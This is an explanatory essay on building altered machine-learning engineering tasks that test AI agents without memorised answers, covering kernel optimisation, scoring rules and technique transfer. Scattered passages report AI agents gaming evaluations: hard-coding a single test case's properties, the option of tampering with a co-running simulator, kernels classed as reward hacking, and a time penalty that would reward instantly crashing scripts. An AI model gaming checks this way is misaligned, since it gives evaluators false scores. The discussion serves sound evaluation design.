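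He next tried a new problem, taken from one of his harder pieces of work at Anthropic, which was to transpose data (swap its rows and columns) without bank conflicts. Fast on-chip memory is divided into banks, each of which can serve one request per cycle. If each column of an 8 × 8 table lies in a single bank, reading a row takes one cycle and reading a column takes eight. A standard fix is to shift each row one place further than the row above, which spreads every row and every column over all eight banks.

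Claude Opus 4.5 rearranged the whole computation so that the data no longer needed transposing, an optimization Hume had not thought of. This would not have worked in the original job, so Hume changed the problem to rule it out. Claude then made progress but found the best solution only after Hume gave it more time to think. Hume abandoned the problem before any candidate had tried it.

The fourth design was inspired by Zachtronics games, in which players write tiny programs for odd machines. In one, *Shenzhen I/O*, each chip holds about ten instructions and can store only one or two numbers. Players get around this limit by using the current position in the program as memory. For example, a program that alternates between two outputs can have separate code for each, so reaching the second section means the first output has already been sent.

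Hume wrote puzzles with a similarly small instruction set and scored solutions by instruction count instead of speed. He also left out debugging tools so that candidates had to build their own. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he gave it, which was of medium to high difficulty. He wrote more puzzles, and colleagues less familiar with them than he was could still beat the model. Early scores correlated well with the quality of candidates' past work.

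### Cycle counts

Anthropic then released the old test to the public. Hume published these results for Anthropic's models, all comparable with the second version of the test. The last column is calculated from that version's starting score, which Mintlify gives as 18,532 cycles.

| Model | Running time | Cycles | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One casual session | 1,790 | 10.4 |
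| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | 1,579 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours | 1,548 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | 1,487 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with an improved agent program | Many hours | 1,363 | 13.6 |

The public release starts from slower code that takes 147,734 cycles. The same finished program, which takes 1,363 cycles, achieves a 108-fold speedup over that code.

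Opus 4's best result is just above 2,048 cycles, which is how long the lookups take if none are replaced. *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* (dmytro.bearblog.dev) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached 2,160 cycles in about half an hour and barely improved in the next two hours. Both systems may have been limited by the lookups because they found no way to replace them.

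In January 2026 the best human solution was well ahead of Claude's. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* reports reaching 1,218 cycles in February. Paradigm has since listed 1,378 cycles for Claude Opus 4.8 in three hours and 999 for Claude Fable 5 in four. These were single runs, and Paradigm warns that they may not be reproducible. They also came after the test was public and people had begun to explain its tricks online, so contamination could explain part of the improvement.

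### Did the puzzles hold because they lacked precedents?

Hume says the transposition problem failed because it was familiar. He had worked out his solution from first principles, but Claude could draw on the solutions of engineers who had struggled with transposition and bank conflicts on many platforms. Claude had fewer precedents to draw on for the tiny instruction set.

The results fit this explanation, but Hume also changed several other things. The puzzles reward short programs instead of fast ones, and they consist of several small problems instead of one large one. Thinking time may also matter, since the transposition problem looked safe until he let Claude think for longer, and he does not report whether he tried this with the puzzles. On the older test, extra hours and a better agent program cut the same model's result from 1,790 cycles to 1,363. The puzzles also have some precedent,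 because players of Zachtronics games discuss their solutions online.

Hume's account covers only Opus 4.5, and no later model's results on the puzzles appear to be public. Later models have made progress on the older test, which is reason to doubt that the puzzles are still too hard for AI models.

The change also made the test less realistic, which Hume regrets. The transposition problem came from real work at Anthropic, and Opus 4.5 could solve it. A model's failure on the puzzles is therefore weak evidence of how much it could speed up Anthropic's kernels. This matters more to someone measuring AI research ability than to an employer, who can compare puzzle scores with candidates' past work.

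### Changing the operation or the input shapes

An evaluator who wants tasks closer to real work can still ask for a fast kernel but change the operation, its input shapes or the hardware.

How hard a kernel is to write depends heavily on the operation. *MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 285 kernel tasks. On Nvidia GPUs, the three best models wrote correct activation functions 89% of the time on average, but correct convolutions only 14% of the time. An earlier benchmark had put both in the same difficulty class.

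Unusual operations can also have easy shortcuts. One task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on the diagonal, by another matrix. The supplied PyTorch code builds the full diagonal matrix and runs a general matrix multiplication, which takes about 2n³ FLOPs. Claude Sonnet 4 instead multiplied each row of the other matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which takes n² FLOPs.

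The size of a speedup depends heavily on how much effort people have already put into the reference. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du et al., 2026) had agents write kernels for Arm processors and compared them with existing library kernels. For one normalisation step, the library's kernel was only 1.3 times as fast as plain code, and the agents' kernels were typically 6 times as fast as the library's. For matrix multiplication with compressed weights, the library's kernel was 25 to 29 times as fast as plain code, and agents reached only 57% to 69% of its speed. Across 79 kernels, agents gained less where experts had already achieved larger speedups. A large speedup on an obscure operation may therefore mean only that nobody had tuned the reference.

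Changing the input shapes is a smaller alteration. A library kernel has to handle every shape, whereas a kernel for known shapes can use block sizes that divide them evenly and omit the code that handles leftover elements. Huang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 write 18 matrix kernels for the exact shapes in two language models. Compared with llama.cpp, a popular program for running such models, the new kernels processed prompts 1.30 to 1.57 times as fast but generated text only 1.04 to 1.10 times as fast. Memory traffic probably explains the difference, because generation rereads all the weights for every token. Fixing the shapes can change which kernel is best, but it adds little novelty because tuning a kernel to its shapes is routine engineering.

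### Changing the hardware

New hardware is a better test of Hume's explanation, because the operation can stay the same while the number of published examples falls. The 2026 survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* lists available training data, which is mainly code in Triton and in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language. Much less code is public for AscendC (Huawei's chips), Pallas (Google's TPUs) or NKI (Amazon's Trainium).

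| Source | Model and conditions | Language | Correct kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, one attempt | CUDA | 47.0% |
| | | Pallas | 8.4% |
| | | AscendC | 2.1% |
| Chun | GPT-5.2, best of four attempts | CUDA | 92% |
| | | AscendC | 14% |
| Tang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, one attempt | NKI | 6.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8, up to ten rounds with a compiler and a correctness test | NKI | 77.3% |

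*A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) cites the GPT-5.2 figures from earlier work. Tang, Huan and colleagues (2026) ran the Trainium tests reported in *NKI-Agent*. The three sets of tasks differ, so only comparisons within a set are safe.

The first attempts often failed because the models did not know what the language contained. In tests by Wen and colleagues, three quarters of the failures to compile AscendC code involved functions or other names that do not exist. No model wrote a correct matrix multiplication in AscendC when the only example it had was an addition kernel, but three models got between 24% and 35% right when the example was a matrix kernel. Chun cites a similar effect for Pallas, where selected documentation raised the share of correct attempts from 5.8% to 37.3%.

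A compiler can supply some of the missing knowledge too. In a typical run Tang and colleagues describe, the agent calls a multiplication function that does not exist, learns the right name from the error message, and then corrects the block sizes and the way it adds up partial results. The compiler may not account for all of the rise from 6% to 77.3%, because the higher score also relied on a prompt with templates for inputs of different dimensions. Tang and colleagues tested the kernels only for correctness, not speed.

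Chun measured speed on a new chip from the Korean company FuriosaAI. The chip's programming language has little documentation. For a competition entry, agents using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra worked for 12 days on three kernels from the language model Gemma-4-12B. They summarised the manual, wrote small programs to measure the chip, and turned compiler errors into a list of 141 rules. One measurement showed that the chip's two halves together loaded data only 1.47 times as fast as one half, so the agents knew not to plan on twice the speed.

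| Kernel | Starting cycles | Final cycles | Speedup | Cycles needed to move the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projection | 250,514 | 66,817 | 3.75 | 54,600 |
| Attention output projection | 404,633 | 36,227 | 11.17 | 29,000 |
| Feed-forward network | 3,703,473 | 193,246 | 19.16 | 174,000 |

The three speedups differ by a factor of five, mainly because some of the starting kernels were much worse than others. All three final kernels took at most 25% longer than the minimum time needed to move their weights. Where an evaluator can estimate such a minimum, the distance from it is a fairer score than the speedup. Chun did not run the agents without their collected knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how much that knowledge contributed.

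These results support Hume's explanation when it is applied to first attempts, but they also suggest that the protection wears off once an agent has a compiler, documentation and time. The comparison with his puzzles is imperfect, because much of the difficulty of an undocumented chip is not knowing facts about its language, and error messages reveal those facts. A tiny instruction set has few facts to learn, and the difficulty is finding ways to use it.

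The Arm experiment comes closer to the puzzles, because one of its alterations calls for a different way of programming. Huang and colleagues gave agents the same kernels for successive generations of Arm instructions. Moving from one set of vector instructions to its extension, SVE2, hardly changed the scores. With SME2, whose instructions build up a whole block of a matrix at once, three of five models fell to less than half their earlier performance relative to experts. The two Claude models maintained their performance, although Opus 4.8's results varied widely between runs. On one matrix multiplication, Opus 4.8 used the new instructions and reached 94% of the expert kernel's speed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used older vector methods and reached 6%.

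GPT-5.6-luna, a weaker model, did worse when it could use more processor instructions. On one Apple M4 chip, its kernels ran at 14% of expert speed with only the oldest vector instructions and at 8.5% with all of them. The extra instructions cannot have made the best possible kernel slower, so the agent must have lost time on code that failed or ran badly. Access to Arm's documentation raised the agent's score in a related test, but mainly because it went back to the older instructions more often.

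### Checking the output and the time

A fast kernel is worthless if its output is wrong, so evaluators run it and a trusted version on the same random inputs. As in RE-Bench's training-script environment, they have to allow small rounding differences. Wen and colleagues use five random inputs and accept an output if

|output − reference| < 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|

For a reference value of 3, any output between 2.96 and 3.04 passes. This tolerance allows legitimate use of less precise numbers, but an agent could also exploit it by skipping computation that barely affects the result.

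Fixed inputs allow another shortcut. At first, the competition Chun entered used a single test case, and the agents proposed kernels that hard-coded its properties, such as the position of the token in the text. These kernels did less computation and would have been wrong for other inputs. Chun accepted them for a time, then banned them and left their scores out of his results. He estimated that 6 of 10 such shortcuts would have failed once the organisers varied the inputs. Huang and colleagues hide the exact input shapes and values from the agent.

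Kernels are hard to time accurately, partly because a program that starts a GPU kernel usually gets control back before the kernel has finished, so an ordinary clock can stop too early. Wen and colleagues place markers before and after the kernel in the GPU's own queue of work and measure the time between them. Measurements on shared machines also vary. Under the competition's first timing method, repeat runs of the same attention output kernel typically differed by 8.5%, more than most single improvements gained. Chun later compared each new kernel with the current best in up to 11 pairs of runs, and estimates that a useless change would pass a single test 7% to 9% of the time.

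Anthropic's simulator has no such noise, but an agent can tamper with a simulator that runs alongside the agent's code. Anthropic (2026) added warnings about cheating by language models within days of uploading the test. Paradigm runs each submission only to produce a list of instructions, which trusted code then simulates. Paradigm repeats this with nine new random seeds and counts the worst result.

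Even a correct and carefully timed kernel may not help in practice. For instance, when an evaluator runs a kernel repeatedly in isolation, the kernel's inputs may stay in fast memory, whereas a real program would have to fetch them again. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents optimise kernels for speed in isolation, then put the kernels into the training loops of GPT-2 and two image models to see how much of the speedup remained. Depending on the agent, they classed 32% to 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training loop as reward hacking, meaning that the measured score improved without a matching improvement in real training.

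## Changing the loss or the score

The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and the score is the number an evaluator uses to rank finished solutions. In language modelling both are often cross-entropy, computed on different text. They differ in RE-Bench's chatbot environment, where METR scores the chatbot by its win rate, as decided by a judging model. A tiny change to one of the chatbot's weights usually changes none of the verdicts, so the win rate has no useful gradient and the agent has to train the chatbot on a different loss.

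Changing only the training loss in the starting code alters a task very little, because the agent can normally change it back. The agent cannot undo a change to the score. Some evaluators also withhold part of the score from the agent. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) let agents check a development score as often as they like but judge them on held-out data, so a trick that only fits the development data does not improve the final score.

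How much novelty a new score adds depends on how it affects the best solution. It may leave that solution unchanged, replace it with one that textbooks already describe, or make a different method perform best.

### Scores that keep the order

Replacing a score S with g(S), where g is a strictly increasing function, doesn't change how solutions rank. Replacing loss with perplexity is one example. Replacing loss with bits per byte also preserves the ranking if the tokenizer is fixed, but it can change the ranking if the agent is allowed to redesign the tokenizer.

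RE-Bench's restricted-architecture environment uses log(loss − 1.5), where lower is better. The starting code and METR's solution score

log(7.64 − 1.5) = log 6.14 = 1.81

log(4.6 − 1.5) = log 3.1 = 1.13

The 1.5 is presumably a loss that even an excellent model could barely reach. The slope of the score is 1/(loss − 1.5), which is 0.16 at the starting code's loss of 7.64, 0.32 at METR's 4.6 and 0.63 at 3.1. Lowering the loss by 0.1 therefore improves the score about four times as much at 3.1 as at the start. On the scale that sets the starting code at 0 and METR's solution at 1, a loss of 3.1 would score 1.97 with the logarithm and 1.49 without it. The logarithm doesn't make the task more novel, because the agent should still aim for the lowest loss it can get.

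Averages are an exception. Suppose an agent can choose between two risky training methods, each with two equally likely outcomes:

| Method | Possible losses | Mean loss | Mean of log(loss − 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 or 6.2 | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| B | 4.2 or 4.6 | 4.4 | 1.06 |

Method B has the better mean loss, but method A has the better mean score. The score changes faster with loss when the loss is low, so A's good run raises its mean score more than its bad run lowers it. Perplexity has the opposite effect because it grows exponentially with the loss. Mean perplexity is 256 for A and 83 for B.

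An evaluator who averages log(loss − 1.5) over many runs gives agents a reason to take risks, such as using a higher learning rate that sometimes ruins training. This can change which method is best, but it doesn't require a new technique. Ranking by the best run, or by the median of an odd number of runs, avoids the problem because an increasing function never changes which run is best or median.

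The same transformation does little as a training loss. Its gradient is

∇ log(L − 1.5) = ∇L / (L − 1.5)

which points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient and differs only in length. The effect resembles a learning rate that rises as the loss falls. Muon, which rescales each averaged gradient to a standard size before using it, would cancel most of even that.

### When textbooks give the new optimum

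Suppose an electricity company has to forecast demand y with a single number q. Each unit by which the forecast is too low costs 9, because the company must buy power at short notice, and each unit by which it is too high costs 1. If f is the probability density of demand and F(q) is the probability that demand is at most q, the expected cost is

C(q) = 9 ∫_q^∞ (y − q) f(y) dy + ∫_−∞^q (q − y) f(y) dy

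Raising the forecast slightly saves 9 per unit whenever demand turns out higher, which has probability 1 − F(q), and costs 1 per unit otherwise. The derivative is therefore

C′(q) = −9(1 − F(q)) + F(q) = 10F(q) − 9

The derivative of the expected cost is negative while F(q) is below 0.9 and positive above it, so the cost is lowest where F(q) = 0.9, and the best forecast is the 90th percentile of demand. With costs a for under-prediction and b for over-prediction, the same steps show that the best forecast satisfies F(q) = a/(a + b), which gives the median when the two costs are equal.

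If demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the best forecast is 112.8. Its average loss is 17.5, compared with 39.9 for forecasting the mean. An agent that copies a standard forecasting script, which usually predicts the mean, would do badly here.

But the remedy takes one line of code. The agent can train on max(9(y − q), q − y), a loss that statisticians use in quantile regression. Or it can keep the standard script and add the 90th percentile of its past errors to every forecast, which works well if the spread of the errors is about the same in all conditions. Operations textbooks treat the same trade-off as the newsvendor problem, in which a seller decides how many newspapers to stock.

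The new score makes the statistical problem a little harder because fewer observations lie near the 90th percentile than near the median. With the same normally distributed sample, an estimate of the 90th percentile has about 36% more error than an estimate of the median. Reducing that error takes more data or a smoother model, but it doesn't require a new idea.

Classification has an even simpler version. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the model gives a patient a probability p of having it, an alarm is worthwhile when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1. The agent can lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 without retraining the model. Changing the score this way stops a memorised script from working but gives almost no protection against indirect contamination.

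### Counting steps instead of seconds

Changing the score can change which methods win. For example, the NanoGPT speedrun's optimizer track ranks scripts by the number of training steps they need to reach the target loss, whereas the main track ranks them by time.

Contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, which include weight decay, according to Prime Intellect. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that each step uses 524,288 tokens.

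The fixed batch size is essential because a contestant could otherwise double the batch and need fewer steps without a better optimizer. Anyone who copies the track should also define a step as one gradient computation, so that a script can't do two steps' work and count it as one.

Suppose that optimizer A needs 3,000 steps of 100 milliseconds and optimizer B needs 2,900 steps of 110 milliseconds:

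A: 3,000 × 0.100 s = 300 s

B: 2,900 × 0.110 s = 319 s

A finishes in less time, but B takes 100 fewer steps. B would win the main track only if its steps took less than 3.4% longer than A's, since 3,000/2,900 = 1.034. B wins the optimizer track however long its steps take.

This favours optimizers that do a lot of calculation to find a better direction for each update. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that the fastest optimizers in its comparison, including Muon and SOAP, all multiply the gradient by matrices. Adam rescales each entry separately, which takes far less arithmetic.

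SOAP comes from Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *SOAP*. For a weight matrix with gradient G, it works as follows:

1. Keep running averages L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, which record how the gradient's rows and columns vary together.
2. Every f steps, update the eigenvectors of L and R, which form the matrices P and Q.
3. Rotate the gradient into these directions: G′ = PᵀGQ.
4. Apply Adam's rule to G′, which divides each averaged entry by the square root of its average squared size.
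5. Rotate the result back and update the weights.

Adam treats every entry as if it varied independently, and the rotation makes that assumption closer to true. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, Vyas and colleagues count m³ + n³ + 2m²n + 2mn² extra operations per step, plus those needed to update the eigenvectors. With f = 10, updating the eigenvectors takes most of the extra time.

The best choice of f depends on the score. When Vyas and colleagues varied f from 1 to 100, SOAP always beat AdamW (Adam with weight decay), but it did worse the less often it updated the eigenvectors. If time counts, a contestant has to weigh better updates against slower steps, and f = 10 may be a sensible compromise. If only steps count, f = 1 is the obvious choice. Vyas and colleagues also propose variants of SOAP that save time and memory but somewhat increase the loss, such as rotating only the shorter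 side of each matrix. These variants offer no advantage in a contest that counts only steps.

Their measurements also give a rough estimate of how much longer a SOAP step takes than an AdamW step. With batches of 2 million tokens, SOAP needed at least 40% fewer steps but saved only about 35% of the time, so each step took about 0.65/0.60 = 1.08 times as long. With batches of 256,000 tokens, it needed about 25% fewer steps and saved about 15% of the time, so each step took about 1.13 times as long. The optimizer track's batch size is between these two.

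*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares several optimizers on the track. The last column below, calculated from the paper's step counts, shows how long each optimizer's steps could take, relative to Muon's, before its total time exceeded Muon's.

| Optimizer | Steps | Mean validation loss | Break-even step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (single run) | 5,625 | 3.2790 | 0.59 |
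| Adam with Hyperball | 4,875 | 3.2741 | 0.68 |
| Muon, tuned | 3,325 | 3.2790 | 1.00 |
| NorMuon | 3,250 | 3.2789 | 1.02 |
| A SOAP variant with Hyperball | 3,125 | 3.2780 | 1.06 |

NorMuon is a variant of Muon. Hyperball, the paper's own method, can be added to any of these optimizers. It keeps each weight matrix at its initial norm and gives every update a set length, so training mainly changes the direction of the weights.

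Muon beats AdamW on either score, because AdamW would have to run its steps 41% faster than Muon to catch up, and Muon adds under 2% to the time of a step. The new score changes the ranking only among optimizers that need similar numbers of steps. The SOAP variant needs the fewest steps, but it loses that lead on time if each step takes over 6% longer than Muon's. If its steps take as long as the original SOAP's, each would take roughly 6% to 13% longer than Muon's, so the variant would at best tie with Muon on time. This estimate is crude, because Vyas and colleagues used larger models and a single GPU, while contestants could divide the extra work among several GPUs.

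Smaller gains are even more sensitive to the choice of score. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* reports that a new Muon variant, HyMUON, reached a mean loss of 3.2783 in 3,200 steps, against 3.2787 in 3,250 steps for a tuned version of ordinary Muon. Measured in training time, this gain would disappear if each HyMUON step took 1.6% longer than a Muon step. Tuning seems to matter at least as much as the choice between such similar optimizers, since the Muon baseline that Wen, Dang and colleagues used needed 3,325 steps, 75 more than the tuned version.

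According to Prime Intellect, the changes that win on the track include, besides better matrices, limits on the size of weights and updates, schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. Contestants cannot judge such changes from the middle of a run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* warns that the ranking of two optimizers can flip while the learning rate falls towards the end of training. To find out whether 3,100 steps are enough, a contestant generally has to complete a run with a schedule planned for about that length.

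Scoring by step count makes an unusual solution the best one, but that solution doesn't have to be unpublished. Claude Code's record script used SOAP, which had been public since 2024.

### Scores that join conflicting aims

A score can also combine aims that conflict. In RE-Bench's settings-prediction environment, METR combines the loss at the chosen setting with the error in the agent's forecast of that loss. Suppose for simplicity that the two count equally and that lower is better. One width has an expected loss of 3.50 and a likely forecast error of 0.10, for a total of 3.60. Another has an expected loss of 3.53 and a likely error of 0.02, for a total of 3.55. The agent should choose the second width because it can predict the result better, even though the expected loss is slightly worse. A laboratory about to pay for the large run might well prefer the first width.

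*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) changes the speedrun's score to reward both speed and quality. The score depends on the time taken to reach the target loss of 3.28 and adds a bonus of w(3.28 − L) for finishing at a lower loss L. The weight w sets how many seconds a further drop in loss is worth.

Suppose the clock in a score of this form runs until training ends. If the loss falls by 0.001 every 4 seconds near the target and the bonus for that drop is worth 10 seconds, the agent should train past 3.28 until the next 0.001 would take longer than 10 seconds. If the bonus is worth only 2 seconds, the agent should stop at the target as before. A small bonus, like a generous budget, can therefore leave the best strategy unchanged.

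Neither the running time of a script nor its final loss has a usable gradient with respect to the text an agent writes. Tian and Yang trained their agent, the small language model Qwen3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning, which gets around this. If the agent writes a proposal y with probability p(y) and the proposal earns a reward r(y), the average reward changes with the agent's weights as

∇ Σ p(y) r(y) = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇ log p(y)

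The right-hand side depends only on the value of the reward, not its derivative. A program can estimate it by sampling proposals and running them, then make the successful ones more likely. The same method works for a chatbot's win rate.

The agent described its changes to the speedrun script, and a larger model wrote the code. One successful edit combined a Triton kernel for Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration, which shortens each step, with a learning rate that starts low and rises, which can help the model learn more from each step. Both techniques are standard, so the agent met the joint score by working separately on step time and learning per step.

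Tian and Yang also changed what the agent was learning to maximise. An ordinary version learned from the reward alone, while theirs learned from

r − ρδ

where δ is the time the script takes and ρ is an estimate of the best achievable reward per unit of time. Suppose one script scores 0.80 in 13 seconds and another 0.70 in 5. The second has the higher rate, 0.14 per second. With ρ = 0.14, the adjusted rewards are −1.02 and 0, so the agent learns to prefer the faster script despite its lower score.

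With the same time budget, their version got 85.7% further below the target loss of 3.28 than the ordinary one. Both margins may be small, so this percentage is a poor measure of the absolute difference in loss. On 22 data-science tasks from the benchmark MLE-Bench, their version did 19.2% better on average, leaving out the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements.

In one of those tasks, identifying the author of a passage, the ordinary agent trained 1,200 decision trees on two kinds of features, which took 13 seconds and reached a loss of 0.727. The agent that had to account for time used logistic regression, a much simpler method, on word or character counts and reached 0.469 in 5 seconds. The aims didn't conflict here, since the faster model also had the lower loss.

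The time penalty created a loophole. A script that crashes on its first line gets no reward but takes almost no time, so its adjusted reward is close to zero. A working script whose reward per second is below ρ has a negative adjusted reward, so the agent would have learned to write scripts that fail immediately. Tian and Yang closed the loophole by giving every failed script a reward of −10 and penalizing it as if it had run for the full time limit.

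## Whether published techniques still work after the alteration

An agent that knows the literature will probably begin an altered task with methods that worked on the base problem. The transfer ratio, T, measures how much of a method's benefit survives the change of rules:

T = (gain in the altered task) / (gain in the base problem)

For a loss or test score, the gain is the improvement from adding the technique. For training time or number of steps, the logarithm of the speedup is a better measure, because successive speedups multiply and so their logarithms add. A T near 1 means full transfer, a T between 0 and 1 means partial transfer, and a negative T means the technique now does harm.

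### Full, partial and negative transfer

Muon keeps its full advantage over AdamW when the speedrun is scored by steps instead of time. On the optimizer track, AdamW needed 5,625 steps and Muon needed 3,325, a gain of ln(5,625/3,325) = 0.526. If each Muon step takes 2% longer than an AdamW step, the gain in time is 0.526 − ln 1.02 = 0.506, so T, the ratio of the step gain to the time gain, is 0.526/0.506 = 1.04.

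Gated feed-forward networks transfer partially to a model that may not divide or exponentiate. The popular version, SwiGLU, multiplies the input x by two learned matrices, applies a curve containing a sigmoid to one of the results, and then multiplies the two results entry by entry. The sigmoid breaks the rule, but an agent can leave the curve out:

output = W₂((W₁x) ⊙ (Vx))

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested both versions in a model with 223 million parameters. The loss was 1.838 with an ordinary ReLU network, 1.789 with SwiGLU and 1.798 without the curve. The gain fell from 0.049 to 0.040, so T is 0.82. In runs an eighth as long, the same calculation gives 0.60. The rest of the model still used division, so these figures are only a rough guide to METR's restricted-architecture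 environment.

Layer stacking is an example of transfer turning negative. The method trains a shallow model, copies its layers to make a deeper one and continues training, which makes the early steps faster. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) tested it on Google's T5-Base language model with three time budgets. The scores below measure how closely the model's answers to written instructions match reference answers. The last column treats the six-hour budget as the base problem.

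| Budget | Ordinary training | Layer stacking | Gain | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 34.2 | 38.9 | 4.7 | 1 |
| 12 hours | 38.3 | 39.2 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 24 hours | 39.5 | 38.9 | −0.6 | −0.13 |

T is unreliable when the gain in the base problem is small. In the speedrun, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0018 from random seeds alone. If a technique lowers the loss by 0.020 in the base problem and 0.010 in the altered task, single runs give a T of 0.5 with an error of about 0.1. If the gains are 0.002 and 0.001, the error is about 1, which makes the estimate useless. The evaluator should also tune the learning rate separately with and without the technique in both tasks, because a difference in tuning can be mistaken for a difference in transfer.

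### How often techniques transfer

Narang and colleagues wanted to know why so few proposed changes to the transformer had caught on. They reimplemented more than 40 of them in one Google codebase and kept the training settings almost entirely fixed. They trained each model on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then on three language tasks. They also trained separate models to translate English into German.

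Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were usually small, such as a new activation function, or needed more parameters or computing time. For example, one change to the output layer improved results but made training almost 40% slower. The other changes that helped were first developed in the same codebase.

The role of the codebase suggests that a gain can depend on details the paper never mentions, which makes published methods harder to reuse. It may also reflect who did the work, since three of the study's co-authors, Noam Shazeer, Yi Tay and William Fedus, had proposed several of the techniques that did well. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code for mistakes, and all six who replied said it was correct.

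Poor tuning could also explain the disappointing results, so the team tried 25 configurations of one such design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182. But testing one design doesn't show whether better tuning would have helped the others.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with mostly newer techniques. The researchers made 19 changes to a model with 1.2 billion parameters and averaged its results on 12 tests. Six changes raised the average by more than twice the standard deviation between seeds, six lowered it by as much, and seven fell in between. Nineteen comparisons at the usual 5% level have a 62% chance of producing at least one false success, so the researchers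 also applied a stricter threshold, which only two changes passed. With one of these, HybridNorm, training broke down on all three seeds at 3 billion parameters.

Neither study tuned each technique separately, so both mainly measure how published methods perform when added to an existing recipe. An agent with time to adjust the recipe could get better results.

In *Cramming*, Geiping and Goldstein (2022) gave themselves one GPU and one day to train a language model like Google's BERT from scratch, a task much like those that evaluators now give to agents. They scored the model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Their fastest GPU could perform at most 13 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in a day, about 2% of what Google had available for the original BERT.

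Most published changes to the architecture made no difference. Smaller models ran faster but learned less from each token, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Most of the useful changes, such as removing the bias terms from linear layers, reduced the computation in each training step without shrinking the model. Better-filtered text and a learning-rate schedule fitted to the one-day training limit also helped.

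| Training on one RTX A6000 GPU for a day | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Original BERT recipe | 52.2 |
| Published recipe for eight GPUs | 72.9 |
| Geiping and Goldstein's recipe | 78.6 |
| *For comparison: fully trained BERT* | 80.9 |

The recipe for eight GPUs was also designed to train BERT within a day. It did worse on one GPU mostly because it used a larger model. Evidently, a recipe can remain largely effective under a tighter budget and still be far from the best choice.

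Kaddour and colleagues tested six methods whose inventors had reported faster training. After 24 hours of training, none gave a clear improvement on downstream language tasks. A BERT model trained with layer stacking scored 79.4 on GLUE, compared with 78.3 for ordinary training, but this difference was no larger than the baseline's standard deviation of 1.1. The optimizer Sophia, which its inventors had described as twice as fast as AdamW, showed no speedup even when the researchers ignored the time its extra calculations took.

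### Why techniques fail

The most obvious reason a technique fails is that it needs a forbidden operation. Softpick, the only change to pass both of Zhao and colleagues' filters, computes ReLU(softmax(s) − 1/n) for a list s of n attention scores. A ban on division and exponentials rules out both Softpick and QK-Norm, which normalises queries and keys.

Banning one technique can also stop permitted techniques from working if they depend on it. When Geiping and Goldstein kept their own training schedule but restored BERT's original architecture, the GLUE average fell from 78.6 to 27.7. Moving layer normalisation to the start of each block, along with two smaller changes, raised it to 76.7. Their high learning rates worked only with normalisation in that position. In RE-Bench's restricted-architecture environment, the agent has to replace the normalisation, so published learning rates may fail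 there too.

A limit on training time causes a different problem, because some techniques only start to help after the time has run out. Large models are a common example, because they learn more from each token but process fewer tokens per hour. Other techniques prevent problems that don't occur in short runs. BERT used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training to reduce memorisation. Geiping and Goldstein removed it from the main training stage because their one-day run never repeated any text, so dropout only slowed learning.

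Changing only the compute budget can require different methods. Q Labs, which organises *NanoGPT Slowrun*, divides the contest into four tracks with budgets from 15 minutes on eight H100s to unlimited compute, and reports that contestants' approaches differ considerably between tracks.

Techniques can also overlap. In the tests of Zhao and colleagues at 3 billion parameters, QK-Norm raised the average score by 1.39 percentage points, and Selective Attention, which learns to ignore distracting tokens, raised it by 1.07. Together they raised it by 1.18. Adding QK-Norm to a model that already had Selective Attention thus gained 0.11 points, which gives a T of 0.08. These were single runs, but the overlap also appeared at 1.2 billion parameters, where the pair did worse than either technique alone. Overlap may partly explain why gains shrank so quickly in Parameter Golf.

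Sometimes the technique works as well as ever, but its original gain was exaggerated because the baseline was poorly tuned. Suppose a paper reports that a new optimizer is twice as fast as AdamW, but better settings alone would have made AdamW 1.4 times as fast. The optimizer's own contribution is 2/1.4, or 1.43. In an altered task with a well-tuned starting script, T then appears to be

ln 1.43 / ln 2 = 0.51

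although the optimizer has lost nothing in the move.

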